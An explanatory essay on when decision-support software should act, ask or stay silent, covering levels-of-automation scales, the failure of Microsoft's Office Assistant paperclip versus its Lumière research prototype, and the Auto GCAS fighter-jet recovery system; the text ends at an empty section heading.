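# When decision-support agents should act, ask or stay silent

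## What initiative and autonomy mean in decision support

A decision-support system is software that informs, recommends or carries out choices for which a person remains responsible. Route planners, drug-interaction checkers and cockpit warning displays are examples. Some systems wait for a question, while others take the initiative, which means they make a suggestion, ask a question or act without being asked. Engineers have argued since at least the 1970s about how much a machine should do by itself, and they now also argue about language-model agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps to carry out a task.

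Suppose a colleague emails to ask whether the user could talk on Thursday, maybe around three, and the user's email assistant detects what looks like a meeting request. The assistant can do nothing, underline the date so that a click opens Thursday's calendar, ask whether the user wants to set up a meeting, fill in an invitation and leave it unsent, or book the hour and send the invitation. The best choice depends on how likely the user is to want a meeting and how bad each mistake would be. Decision theorists combine these in each option's expected utility.

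### Who starts and who may finish

An assistant shows initiative when it starts a task without being asked. Its autonomy is the range of decisions it may carry out without a person's approval. An assistant that pops up to offer a booking has initiative but almost no autonomy. One that waits until the user types "find the four of us an hour this week", then compares the calendars and sends the invitations, has a good deal of autonomy but no initiative.

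*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) discusses two programs from Pattie Maes's group at the MIT Media Laboratory that illustrate the difference between initiative and autonomy. Letizia watched a person browse the web, collected keywords from the pages they visited, and looked ahead along the links for pages that matched. Someone who read a lot about scuba diving would learn, without asking, that there were scuba pages a few clicks away, but would still decide whether to visit them. A Kasbah user could tell the program to sell a second-hand CD within two months, starting at $12 and going no lower than $9. The program then negotiated with other people's agents within those limits while the user did something else.

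"Autonomy" has a second meaning that causes confusion. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes self-sufficiency, the ability to operate without help, from self-directedness, which is freedom from outside control. A Roomba is self-sufficient because it vacuums a room without help. NASA's engineers kept tight control of the Mars rover, so it had little self-directedness. Autonomy as permission belongs with self-directedness. A program may be able to send an invitation without having permission to send it, and making it more capable does not settle whether to give it more permission.

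Who starts is also a separate question from which part of the work a machine does. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, a thesis on systems that shift tasks between person and machine during the work, treats the authority to make that shift as a separate variable. The operator or the computer can hold this authority, or they can share it by making suggestions and approving each other's. Earlier studies had found that this authority and the type of automation independently affected performance, workload and situation awareness (the operator's grasp of what is going on). Researchers use the term "mixed initiative" when either the person or the machine may start the next step.

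### The ten-level scale

The standard measure of autonomy comes from work on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely operate undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms. Nobody could then build a fully autonomous machine for such work, so, according to Johnson and colleagues, the pair proposed levels of automation to get some of the benefit without one. Their original table ran to three pages, but most later authors cite a ten-line condensation.

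| Level | What the computer does | In the email case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The user finds an hour and writes the invitation |
| 2 | Offers every option | It lists all free hours |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It lists three |
| 4 | Suggests one | It proposes Thursday at three |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | It sends the invitation after a click |
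| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It sends in ten minutes unless the user cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It sends and reports |
| 8 | Acts, and informs only if asked | It sends, and the user can look it up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs only if it decides to | It sends, and software settles whether to mention it |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | It runs the calendar and takes no instructions |

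The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for users who may be away from the screen. If a user is asleep when the system asks about an action, a level 5 system in effect treats the lack of an answer as refusal and doesn't act, while a level 6 system treats it as consent and goes ahead.

The scale does not measure initiative. Johnson and colleagues trace this to the functions in the 1978 table, where only the human can request options and only the computer can "tell". The person therefore always starts the exchange, and has an implied duty to monitor what follows. The email assistant doesn't fit this pattern because it starts without a request. Two assistants could both be at level 4 even if one suggested an hour only when asked and the other interrupted its user with suggestions all day.

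### Four functions, each with its own level

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can have a different level of automation for each. The email assistant might read every incoming message without asking, work out by itself that this one contains a request and that Thursday at three is free, propose only that hour, and send nothing until the user approves. That is close to full automation for the first two functions, level 4 for the third and level 5 for the fourth.

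Such a profile is sensible because it gives a program less permission as the consequences of its actions get harder to undo. Misreading an email does no harm while the error stays inside the program, but a wrong invitation reaches other people, who may rearrange their day around it.

The early functions can influence the decision more than they appear to. An assistant that lists three free hours and leaves out a fourth has made part of the choice, whatever its official level. Johnson and colleagues ask who really holds the power when a machine filters the options and the person has no other way to know what they were. For this reason, they doubt that the levels form a true ranking.

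### What a teammate needs beyond permission

A scale of permissions leaves out most of what makes people easy to work with. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) begins with human teams. Team members make a mostly tacit agreement, which the paper calls a Basic Compact, to pursue shared goals and repair misunderstandings. They can predict and redirect one another, and they maintain common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share. Anyone who drops out of the agreement has to signal it. For example, a driver who breaks the rules of the road to rush someone to hospital puts on the emergency blinkers, so other drivers know not to count on the usual behaviour.

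In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) identified two properties that designers must build into machines from the beginning. Observability lets users see what the machine is doing and what it will do next. Directability lets them redirect it smoothly when they see a need to step in. At MITRE, a US research organisation, McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018) later turned these ideas into requirements for developers in their *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*. Under these requirements, an observable system shows people the sources and calculations behind a recommendation, and a directable one lets them stop a process, change its course, switch between levels of autonomy or take over by hand. Predictability extends observability to the future, so that users can anticipate what the machine will do and where the situation is heading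 if nothing changes. The email assistant would meet these requirements in a modest way if it highlighted the sentence that triggered it, showed the invitation before sending it, and obeyed a standing instruction never to book Fridays.

McDermott and colleagues also want machines to speak up unprompted when something relevant changes, for instance when an obstacle to the goal appears. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) offers some support for this, citing observations that human teams generally perform better when their members volunteer information. But people who volunteer information have usually judged that a colleague needs it. A machine that spoke up as often without that judgement would probably achieve little.

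Too little initiative can be dangerous too. Klein and colleagues describe aircraft automation that invisibly compensates for the uneven lift caused by ice on a wing. The crew may learn of the problem only when the automation is near the limit of what it can correct, and then take over late and unprepared. The automation had plenty of autonomy but too little initiative, because it did not give the pilots an early, unrequested warning.

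But more initiative makes a system harder to predict. Klein and colleagues warn that the more a system adapts to its operator's way of working, the less willing the operator may be to adapt to the system, because it keeps changing. Their remedy is policy, meaning explicit limits on the system's behaviour that people can change while it runs. Signalling and monitoring also take time and effort, which they expect every team member to help keep low.

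### The quarrel over levels

Johnson and colleagues go further and argue that levels are the wrong foundation for designing human-machine teams. The title of the 1978 table limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", but later researchers applied it to whole systems, where it measures little. The driverless cars in the Urban Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, were fully autonomous at driving the course but far from autonomous at fetching groceries. Almost any machine is fully autonomous if the task is defined narrowly enough. Sheridan himself later remarked that people had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected".

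They replace levels with interdependence, meaning what each party needs from the other at each step. Some interdependence is hard, as when a machine cannot start until a person approves. The rest is soft, meaning help that the task does not strictly require, such as a warning to watch one's step or a remark that it has started to rain. In their observation, great teams handle soft interdependence better than good teams do. Nearly all their examples of it are acts of initiative, which the ten levels leave out.

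The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) defends the scale, agreeing with David Kaber and Mica Endsley, who answered its critics in 2018. They argue that level taxonomies give the vague word "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning for a given function and let experimenters systematically measure how automation affects workload, awareness and performance. That seems right for a single decision. The scale captures precisely whether an unanswered prompt blocks a booking or releases it, which is important to know, but "level 6" conveys very little about an assistant as a whole.

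### Direct manipulation or delegation

In early 1997, Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Maes debated before two conference audiences whether software should ever take the initiative. Shneiderman argued for direct manipulation, a term he coined in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, act in small reversible steps and see the result at once. He showed a chart of 4,700 young offenders, plotted by age and by the days they had waited for a decision on their treatment. His team at first took the odd lines across it for a bug, but each line turned out to be a group arrested in a drug bust, in one county on the same day and on the same charge. He said it was hard to see how anyone could program an agent to anticipate patterns like that. Responsibility was his central theme, and he argued that people who see and control what happens can answer for it.

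Maes thought that kind of control was no longer adequate, because the web changed constantly and had no structure to display, new users had little training, and people had more and more to keep track of. She argued that overloaded people delegate tasks, and said she would not want to repair her car's engine even if she had a perfect interface for doing it.

Maes and Shneiderman both made concessions. Maes called agents a complement to good interfaces, insisted that users must be able to understand and bypass them, and agreed that the most successful agents so far were nearly invisible, by which she meant that they had no cartoon character on the screen. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" by accepting that software may adapt below the surface, as a car engine adjusts to the temperature, as long as the pedal always does the same thing. Klein and colleagues later objected to automation that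 people barely notice, but they were complaining about hidden activity, and on that issue the three positions are closer than they sound.

Then someone in the audience asked about time-critical decision support, in medicine or the cockpit. Maes replied that she had deliberately worked on problems where errors did little harm, because it would be very hard to make agents that are always right. Shneiderman said that operators who are unsure what automation will do tend to switch it off, and that in an emergency people can only do what they have rehearsed. So Maes's case for initiative depends on errors being minor, such as a wrong web page, and doesn't extend to errors as serious as a wrong drug dose.

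### Scripts, false alarms and misses

The simplest way to give a machine initiative is to write it a script. In a pre-scripted situation, the designers have foreseen the case and specified a fixed response and a trigger, the observed pattern that starts it. Lyons and colleagues describe automation similarly, as able to detect when a variable crosses a threshold and run a preset reaction, but without the authority to decide in which contexts it operates.

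Qantas Flight 32 shows the limits of scripted responses when many faults occur at once. Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, recount how an engine of the Airbus A380 broke apart after take-off from Singapore in November 2010 and debris damaged many other systems. For more than 90 minutes the crew worked through alerts on the aircraft's monitoring display, which often directed them to repeat actions they had already completed, while a fuel leak pushed the aircraft further out of balance. The display had responses for the separate faults, but its logic could not account for the situation as a whole. The crew eventually set the prescribed actions aside, asked what still worked, built a plan from that and landed safely.

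A trigger can be wrong even in a situation that was foreseen. A false alarm is an intervention when no help was needed, as when the assistant offers to schedule a lunch that took place last week. A miss is silence when help was needed, perhaps because the colleague wrote only "same time as usual?". Klein and colleagues observe that designers usually use a fixed threshold to decide when an agent should speak, and that a threshold that doesn't account for context tends to produce an agent that speaks too soon and too often, or too late and too little. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires better information about the situation.

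People who design or evaluate such a system face a series of decisions, in roughly this order. They first establish whether the situation is one the designers prepared for, and what happens if a person follows wrong advice. They then set how confident the agent must be to ask rather than stay silent, and to act rather than ask. Next they consider whether the message can wait for a pause in the work, who decides if nobody answers before the deadline, and whether the agent can track elapsed time. Some actions need permission however confident the agent is, and people have to specify those actions in advance. Afterward, someone must test whether the interventions help, and withdraw the agent's initiative where it is inappropriate. Microsoft's Office Assistant, the animated paperclip of the late 1990s, failed at several of these steps.

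## The Office Assistant and why it failed

### From Microsoft Bob to Office 97

Microsoft launched Bob, a package of home software, in January 1995, before it introduced the paperclip. Steven Sinofsky, who led the design of Office 97, describes Bob in *042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown*, a chapter of his online memoir, Hardcore Software. Bob covered the Windows screen with drawings of a house. Users clicked a chequebook to manage their money or a pad of paper to write a letter, and an animated puppy guided them. Users complaining to an airline about lost luggage would find a sample letter and a list of airlines' addresses.

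Few people bought Microsoft Bob, and technical reviewers disliked the extra layer it added over Windows. According to Salon's *Tough Room for the 'Toons* (1997), users could not turn off its cartoon helpers, and Sinofsky said one of the most important things Microsoft learned was that people wanted to escape them.

The thinking behind Bob drew heavily on research by Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves of Stanford University, who had evidence that people react to computers socially, somewhat as they do to other people. That finding does not imply that software needs a human-like character. One commenter on Hardcore Software points out that Nass and Reeves showed only that such a character on a screen can produce a social reaction, and never argued for or against using one.

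SIGCIS's *A Light-Hearted Interlude with Clippy*, written for historians of computing, suggests asking why its makers thought the paperclip was a good idea. According to *Hardcore Software*, they made it because Office had become too big for its users. Each release added commands, and Microsoft added manuals, tutorials, daily tips and wizards (dialogs that lead the user through a task one step at a time) until users needed an overview of the help itself. Customers requested features that Office already had.

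Sinofsky's team studied workplaces and found that people who got stuck went to the one colleague who had mastered the software. The team called this person the guru and set out to build a replacement into Office. A guru understands questions in ordinary words, and knows that someone who wants to "print sideways" needs the landscape setting. A guru also looks over people's shoulders to see where they went wrong, and is a calming presence. The Answer Wizard, a help search that shipped with Office 95, already handled questions in ordinary words fairly well. The animated character was meant to calm users.

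Looking over someone's shoulder was harder because it required initiative. Sinofsky concedes that human gurus also struggle to judge how much to help, since too little help leaves the software frustrating and too much makes the user want to hand over the keyboard. Bill Gates doubted the plan from the start. In meetings, he acted out a user repeatedly clicking "next" on a "clown" until the user just wanted it out of the way.

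### How the Lumière prototype offered help

Microsoft Research had been working since 1993 on how software could tell when a user needs help. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013; first published in 1998) describes an Excel prototype that the researchers showed to the Office division in January 1994. The prototype used Bayesian methods, which revise a probability as evidence comes in.

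In one of the paper's examples, a user searches through several menus, selects the entire spreadsheet and then stops. Excel did not normally report these actions to other software, so the researchers needed a special version that sent out a stream of small events, such as a menu opening or a dialog box closing. Because a single event reveals very little, the team wrote a language for describing patterns of events. `Rate` counted how often something happened within a period, `Seq` matched events in a given order, and `Dwell` matched a stretch with no action. With these they could define behaviour such as "menu surfing". The program could also adjust its timing to each person's usual pace, so that a slow worker did not always look stuck.

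The patterns came partly from a study in which hidden human experts advised Excel users. Signs of trouble included searching through menus, pausing suddenly after a burst of activity, undoing a step, closing a dialog box right after opening it, and taking more steps than a task needed.

The model then estimated what the user needed. The researchers distinguished a goal, the task a person is trying to do, from a need, the information or automated action that would help them do it with less time or effort. The prototype calculated a probability for each of about 40 problems, and a separate probability that the user would welcome help at that moment. The program could not infer one from the other, because a person can clearly be making a chart and need no help with it. A pause did not prove that the user was stuck, since the phone might have rung. The model allowed for distraction, the user's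 expertise and the difficulty of the task.

Suppose, hypothetically, that users want help at one moment in ten, which is odds of 1 to 9. If long pauses are four times as common when users want help as when they don't, a pause raises the odds to 4 to 9, or about 31%. If menu searches are ten times as common when users want help, a pause and a search together raise the odds to 40 to 9, or about 82%, assuming the two are independent evidence. With a threshold of 70%, the program would do nothing after the pause alone but would offer help after both.

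The system had to give older observations less weight, because a menu search from ten minutes ago is little help in judging what the user needs now. Experts specified how long an observation kept its full weight and how quickly that weight then fell. Sometimes they used a "likelihood half-life", measured by the number of actions the user had taken since the observation.

When the probability that help was welcome passed a threshold the user had chosen, a small window opened with the most likely advice. Horvitz explains in *Lumiere Project*, the project's web page, that the window did not take over the keyboard, so the user could carry on working. The user could change the threshold with a slider in the window that ran from "bother me less" to "bother me more". If the user ignored the window, the words "Sorry for the Bother..." appeared in its title bar and it closed by itself. The program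 then did not repeat that advice until its estimate of the most likely topics changed.

Wrong guesses caused users little trouble under this design. Users who didn't want help didn't have to click anything, and those who felt pestered could change the program's behaviour without searching for a settings menu.

The prototype described by Horvitz and colleagues also adapted its help to each user in other ways. It kept a lasting record of the tasks they had completed and the help topics they had read, which it could use to update its estimates. When someone typed a question, it recognised about 600 terms and combined the evidence from their words with evidence from their recent actions. It could also monitor a whole session without interrupting and, at the end, recommend reading on the problems it had detected, even if the user had not asked for advice.

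The paper doesn't include a trial of the unrequested help with ordinary users over weeks of work. Horvitz makes the modest claim that the designs "showed promise" for reducing disruption.

### What Microsoft shipped

Microsoft shipped Office 97 in January 1997 with a choice of animated helpers. The default was a paperclip officially named Clippit, which nearly everyone called Clippy. Microsoft based the Office Assistant on Lumière, but Horvitz and colleagues list several differences between the two, which are shown in the table. The table's rule for unrequested tips comes from Horvitz.

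| | Lumière prototype for Excel | Office Assistant in Office 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | About 40 problems in one program | Up to thousands of goals in each program, with shallower models |
| Evidence from actions | Patterns that combine many events over time | A small set of simple actions, and only the latest ones |
| Knowledge of the user | A lasting record of skills and of help topics read | No lasting record and no estimate of competence |
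| Typed questions | The program weighs the words together with recent actions | The program analyses the words alone |
| Unrequested help | Appears when the chance that help is welcome passes the user's threshold | Appears when a simple rule fires |

The Bayesian part of the Office Assistant ran only when someone asked for help. A separate, much simpler system of rules made the character appear with tips. When Horvitz's group heard of this plan, they worried that the tips would distract people. They hoped that later versions would use their method to time the tips, and would show them in windows that users did not have to dismiss. Salon reported in May 1997, after talking to Horvitz, that the optional periodic tips were essentially random.

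The Office Assistant could be quite good when users asked it for help. Sinofsky gives examples in Microsoft's *More about learning from the past*, a blog post written while the company was preparing Office 2007. If a user clicked Print, cancelled, clicked Print again and then clicked the assistant, it would suggest help with printing. Someone who asked how to send Christmas cards to all their contacts would get directions to "mail merge", a term few people would think to search for. He remembers showing this to a woman at the taping of a television interview, and she was astonished.

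Microsoft used careful inference for people who had already asked for help and crude rules for people who hadn't. This was backwards, because someone who clicks the assistant has already shown that help is welcome and can easily reject a bad suggestion. When nobody has asked, the software has to work out whether help is welcome, and Microsoft left out that calculation.

According to Hardcore Software, Microsoft also used the character to deliver Office's ordinary messages, including the question whether to save a file and the notice that a spelling check had finished. This probably made the paperclip harder to ignore, since a movement in its window might be a question that needed an answer. In Office 97 it also blinked and smiled as people worked, and a long enough pause in typing could by itself make it perk up. Lumière had treated a pause as weak evidence to weigh against other explanations.

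### The letter offer

The assistant's most famous line came from one rule in Word. When a user opened a new document, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed Return, the paperclip said that the user seemed to be writing a letter and offered to help. Anyone who accepted got what Hardcore Software calls "an incredibly complicated wizard", with many options that mostly went unused.

Letter writing was a pre-scripted situation, and its trigger was fairly accurate. A person who starts an empty document with "Dear Anna" is very likely writing a letter. The paperclip's remark annoyed people even though it was usually true.

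The Office Assistant's first failure was to treat a user's goal as a need for help. Its rule offered help when it detected a letter, without any sign that the writer was having difficulty. The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip* quotes a Harvard student who said that he "learned how to write letters in grade two". For someone like him, the offer was a false alarm even though the rule had correctly detected a letter. Lumière looked for searching, hesitation and undone steps, none of which appear when a person types a greeting and presses Return. It would probably have left its window closed, though nobody seems to have tested it on this case.

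Users also could not set a confidence threshold for the offer of help, because the rule that triggered it did not use probabilities. They could put up with the offer or turn help off in the settings. The offer was poorly timed too, because it came just after the greeting, when many people already have their first sentence in mind.

The wizard also made new users who wanted help, perhaps with where to put the address, work through a long set of choices about the whole letter. A short answer to their question would have served them better, and it would have made the offer less annoying to users who didn't need it.

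Nass recalls in *How I Made Clippy Lovable*, an excerpt from a 2010 book, that the Office Assistant offered to help write a letter every time a user typed "Dear", however often they had turned it down. Each refusal was evidence of what the user wanted, but the program ignored it.

Sinofsky's team had thought the rule harmless because Word already advertised its letter feature in a yellow bar across the top of the screen. He does not mention similar anger about the bar. If there was none, the trigger alone cannot explain the reaction, and part of the problem was that a cartoon character delivered the message.

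### Reception and withdrawal

Within months of the release, Salon collected complaints from online discussion groups, where users called the Assistant "pesky", "rude" and "abysmally cheerful". One user wrote that they were already irritated by the time they clicked Help, and that the grinning character felt like a slap in the face. Sinofsky answered that such groups were a poor sample, that feedback on the Assistant had been very positive, and that several corporations were upgrading because of it.

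*Clippy and User Experience* (Kennedy, 2004) quotes the Microsoft manager Chris Pratley, who estimated that users were split about evenly between loving and hating the assistant, but said that much of the unhappy half felt strongly. In a comment on Hardcore Software, a former Microsoft employee describes visiting an investment bank in San Francisco where the chief information officer was furious about the paperclip because he saw no use for it and it required more powerful computers. The support staff in the cubicles outside his corner office all had the assistant on their screens, customised as a cat, a dolphin or a robot, and they loved it.

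A single default could not suit both groups. Users could turn the assistant off, but Salon noted that this took some effort, and Pratley admitted that the assistant sometimes came back. Microsoft fixed that fault in Office XP in 2001 and turned the assistant off by default. Its advertisements joked that the assistant had been sacked. A column from Microsoft (2011) points out that the fuss had been about the state of one checkbox, and that the paperclip stayed in Office for another six years for anyone who ticked it. The column adds that few people ever change a default, so the default largely determines whether users are satisfied.

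Microsoft removed the assistant in Office 2007. In *New Rectangles to the Rescue?*, Microsoft's Jensen Harris wrote that it had to come out for good this time, with no option to turn it back on. Harris was a student when Office 97 appeared. He kept the character on his screen for a while so that visitors would think he was cool, but he got tired of it, had papers to write, and turned it off.

### Did the early tests give a warning?

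Harris's experience may help with a puzzle about the tests, because people who worked on the assistant remember very different results.

Kevan Atteberry, who drew the paperclip, told the website Motherboard that the designers began with about 250 characters and spent six months narrowing them down with focus groups and Stanford social psychologists. He said the paperclip became the default because it came out as the most trustworthy, engaging and endearing (quoted in Dice's *Corpse of Microsoft's Clippy Still Offers Valuable Lessons*, 2019). In *Hardcore Software*, Sinofsky also recalls good results. He admits that it is a cliché to say a failed feature tested well, but insists that this one did, and that people praised it more often than most would now believe.

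Roz Ho, a former Microsoft executive, gives another account in the documentary *CODE: Debugging the Gender Gap*. McCue (2015) summarises it in the Fortune article *A new documentary shows what happens when there aren't enough women in tech*. Microsoft spent $100,000 on market tests of the characters. The women in the tests overwhelmingly found most of the characters too male, and 90% disliked them. When Ho told the dozen or so men on the team, they said they didn't see a problem. The product shipped with ten male characters and two female ones.

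*Even Early Focus Groups Hated Clippy* (2015), an article in The Atlantic, quotes Ho at greater length from the same film. The headline is stronger than her words, which were that the results "came back kind of negative". She said most of the women thought the characters were leering at them. The article puts the cost of the data at hundreds of thousands of dollars, which differs from the figure in the other report of the interview.

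These accounts can all be accurate. The paperclip could have ranked above 249 other characters and still have put off most of the women who saw it, because a ranking shows only which option people like best. Sinofsky describes reactions to the whole feature across many tests in several countries, while Ho describes women's reactions to the look of the characters. None of the accounts includes the test data, and McCue gives neither the number of women on the panels nor the men's ratings. The accounts therefore don't show how typical Ho's results were, or whether the team dismissed a warning that should have changed the product. Sinofsky's chapter does not mention the episode.

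A session behind one-way glass was badly suited to detecting the main complaint, which was about repetition. Sinofsky's team did ask how often the assistant should appear, but an hour is too short for people to tire of a repeated message. Those who complained had spent months seeing the assistant offer to help with letters. Pratley, quoted in The Atlantic, described the paperclip as "optimized for first use".

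### Four explanations

Horvitz says the Office Assistant failed because Microsoft left out the part of Lumière that decided when to interrupt. The omission was documented before the product failed. The 1998 Lumière paper states that the product did not use the probability that help was welcome, and Horvitz had told Salon in 1997 that the assistant was "very much a first pass".

The reason for the omission is less certain. In Hardcore Software, Sinofsky recalls that Horvitz gave an interview to The Economist a few years after the release and blamed the failure on Microsoft's using too little of his technology. According to the press account, the company had found his method too cautious and substituted a cruder one so that the paperclip would appear more often. Horvitz confirms on his web page that the product used simple rules and that the plan worried his group, but he gives no motive for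 it. Sinofsky does not say that anyone found the method too cautious. He says that the interview hurt because the assistant was as much the researchers' work as his team's.

Sinofsky offers two explanations in the memoir. One is that the letter trigger was "really *the* mistake", which fits Horvitz's view, since the trigger was the kind of crude rule that Horvitz's group had worried about. The other is that the artificial intelligence "proved inadequate at the time" for deciding when to bring the assistant forward, because Office had too many commands and too many possible decisions at any moment.

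That second claim is hard to reconcile with the paper. Microsoft did not use the inference to decide when the assistant should appear, so the inference can't have failed at that task in the released product. Sinofsky may mean that it did badly during development, or that its suggestions were often poor when people asked for them, but he doesn't say. His point about scale is still serious. Lumière handled about 40 problems in one specially modified program. Office 97 had to cover thousands of goals on computers with little memory, and a version of Lumière built to do that might also have interrupted people at the wrong moments. Horvitz and colleagues report nothing that rules this out.

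Nass judged the assistant as if it were a person and found its manners appalling. It repeated offers that people had refused, gave the same useless answer when they rephrased a question, and never learned their names or preferences. In 1998 Microsoft asked him for evidence that the design could be improved. In Nass's account, he gave the assistant and the user a shared enemy, a tactic that unpopular people use to make friends. After each suggestion, his new version asked whether it had helped. If the user clicked "no", the paperclip said it was angry, opened an email to a manager at Microsoft Support and urged the user to make the complaint tougher. Nass reports that the 25 people he showed it to loved it, including one who had hated the original. Microsoft did not pursue the idea because it made the company the enemy.

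The test shows that a change of manner can win people over even when the help stays the same, but not that bad manners caused the original hostility. Nass describes no comparison group and no measurement of whether people got more work done. A joke that delights someone the first time may also be tiresome by the fiftieth, and the original paperclip had charmed many people at first too.

Nass also says that stopping the assistant's annoying habits, or getting it to learn about users, would have required advanced artificial intelligence. This seems wrong for the worst habit. A few lines of code can count how often someone has declined the letter offer and stop making it after the second time. Lumière was already storing a record of each user's skills several years earlier.

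*Why People Hate the Paperclip*, Luke Swartz's 2003 undergraduate thesis at Stanford, drew on interviews with Word users and an experiment with different on-screen agents. Its abstract names three influences on how users respond to an agent: the labels that people or the software attach to it, its appearance, and its behaviour, such as whether it follows etiquette or tells jokes. The effects of appearance and behaviour depended partly on the label. Sinofsky similarly wondered, in his Microsoft blog post, whether reviewers had panned the assistant because it reminded them of Bob.

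Swartz concluded that both the implementation and the whole concept of a little creature offering help were at fault. As The Harvard Crimson reports, he thought that users must feel in control and that an agent should follow human etiquette, and he identified the paperclip's main fault as its unrequested offer to help with letters. He also found people who thought the paperclip was helpful, or at least entertaining, though he kept his own turned off.

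These accounts mostly fit together. Sinofsky, Nass and Swartz all single out the letter offer. Horvitz explains how it could appear without any estimate of whether people wanted it, Nass explains why it got worse with repetition, and Swartz explains why people felt it more keenly from a character than they might have from a line of text. Ho's account adds that most of the women in the tests found the characters too male, which better timing would not have fixed.

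The main disagreement is about whether Lumière's method would have saved the product. To settle it, ordinary users would have had to try two versions of Office 97 for several months. Both versions would have had the same character and the same advice, but one would have used rules to decide when the character appeared, and the other would have used the probability and the slider. None of the people involved describes such a trial. Horvitz developed the approach further in LookOut, an assistant for email and calendars, but its task was much narrower than helping with all of Office. One former Microsoft employee, commenting on Hardcore Software, draws a harsher conclusion than any of the four and says that a tool like the assistant should only work on demand.

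## Checking whether the situation fits the script

A pilot who has fainted can't ask for help, so some US fighter jets take the controls automatically. They follow a script about as simple as the paperclip's offer to help write a letter, with one trigger and one response.

A scripted intervention is sound when its trigger is closely tied to the need, its response is right in nearly every case that triggers it, false alarms do little harm or are very rare, and the machine can detect when the script's assumptions have failed. Aviation has one system that meets these conditions well, another that met them only as long as people cooperated, and a third whose failure to meet them led to 346 deaths.

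### The jet that pulls itself up

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, prevents crashes in which a working aircraft flies into the ground. In 2003 Pete Mapes, an Air Force colonel and physician, reviewed the accident records. Shapiro reports in *Point of Recovery* that Mapes found most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too late to miss the ground or were unable to react at all, rather than because of combat or mechanical faults.

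The software predicts the jet's path from its satellite position and altitude, and compares that path with a stored map of ground elevations. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the recovery starts when the predicted path touches the terrain profile. The autopilot rolls the jet upright and pulls up at about 5 G (five times the force of gravity) until the aircraft is clear, then returns control to the pilot. Shapiro describes a student who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 G. The instructor, in another F-16, repeatedly radioed "Two recover" as the student's jet dropped from over three miles to below 4,400 feet. The jet was less than four seconds from the ground when it rolled upright and climbed.

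A steep dive is weak evidence of trouble, since fighter pilots dive on purpose. The system therefore waits until a pilot would no longer have time to react. According to Aviation Today (2018), a conscious pilot who knew where the ground was would have pulled up by then, so a dive that continues to that point is nearly conclusive evidence of trouble.

Only a few seconds of reaction time separate a routine dive from a high-risk one. In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, a study of how to bring the system to small private aircraft, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) describe how Air Force flight testers rate dives by the time left to react. More than eight seconds is routine, less than four is medium risk, and less than 2.5 is high risk. Below 1.5 seconds, the testers insist on a trusted automatic recovery system.

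How long a machine can wait depends on how strongly it can respond. Certified civilian autopilots generally stay below 2 G, so a small aircraft has to begin its escape earlier than a fighter, when the pilot may still be about to turn. LeClair and colleagues think that four to ten seconds would be acceptable for a disoriented civilian pilot. Having more escape routes also helps. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* introduces an open-source version that adds climbing turns to the left and right, because slower aircraft climb poorly but can turn quickly.

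The designers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions, which is the system's purpose. If the software cannot verify which way up the aircraft is, it switches itself off, even though a crash may be coming, because a recovery based on a wrong reading could fly a healthy aircraft into the ground. The second requirement lets pilots fly low and in close formation without the system stepping in. The FAA VAIL Project explains that pilots turn off a system that constantly interferes, which leaves them unprotected. LeClair and colleagues report that private pilots often ignore or disable ground-warning systems that give too many needless alerts.

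Pilots wanted the power to override Auto GCAS at any time, and the test team at first gave it to them. But the tester Mark Skoog, quoted by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, said that a 0.3-second override could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of altitude. The team concluded that allowing override at any time reduced protection. LeClair and colleagues still want a civilian pilot to be able to disconnect the system, because an error in the terrain map could trigger an unnecessary recovery. Each position seems right for a different failure, since a disoriented pilot may override a correct recovery, but an alert pilot may need to stop a wrong one.

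The conflict eases when the response takes minutes. Garmin's Autoland can land a light aircraft in an emergency without human help. Its first confirmed activation in service came in December 2025, after a pressurization problem on a flight in Colorado. The pilots were conscious and chose to let it land, according to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*.

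Auto GCAS has a strong record. Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights, without a failure. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots after F-16s began carrying it in 2014. Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers, later counted 11 pilots saved in F-16s and one in an F-22, while the Air Force Safety Center counted three saves in F-22s.

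Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* explains part of the disagreement. In a disputed case from 2016, a disoriented pilot was descending towards the Gulf of Mexico at 9,400 feet a minute when an alert sounded at 1,540 feet, about ten seconds from the water. The pilot then recovered without the software taking control. Calling that a save requires judging what the pilot would have done without the alert. Counting crashes doesn't require that judgement, and the FAA VAIL Project reports that the F-16 system had gone more than eight years without a ground-collision accident.

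### Überlingen

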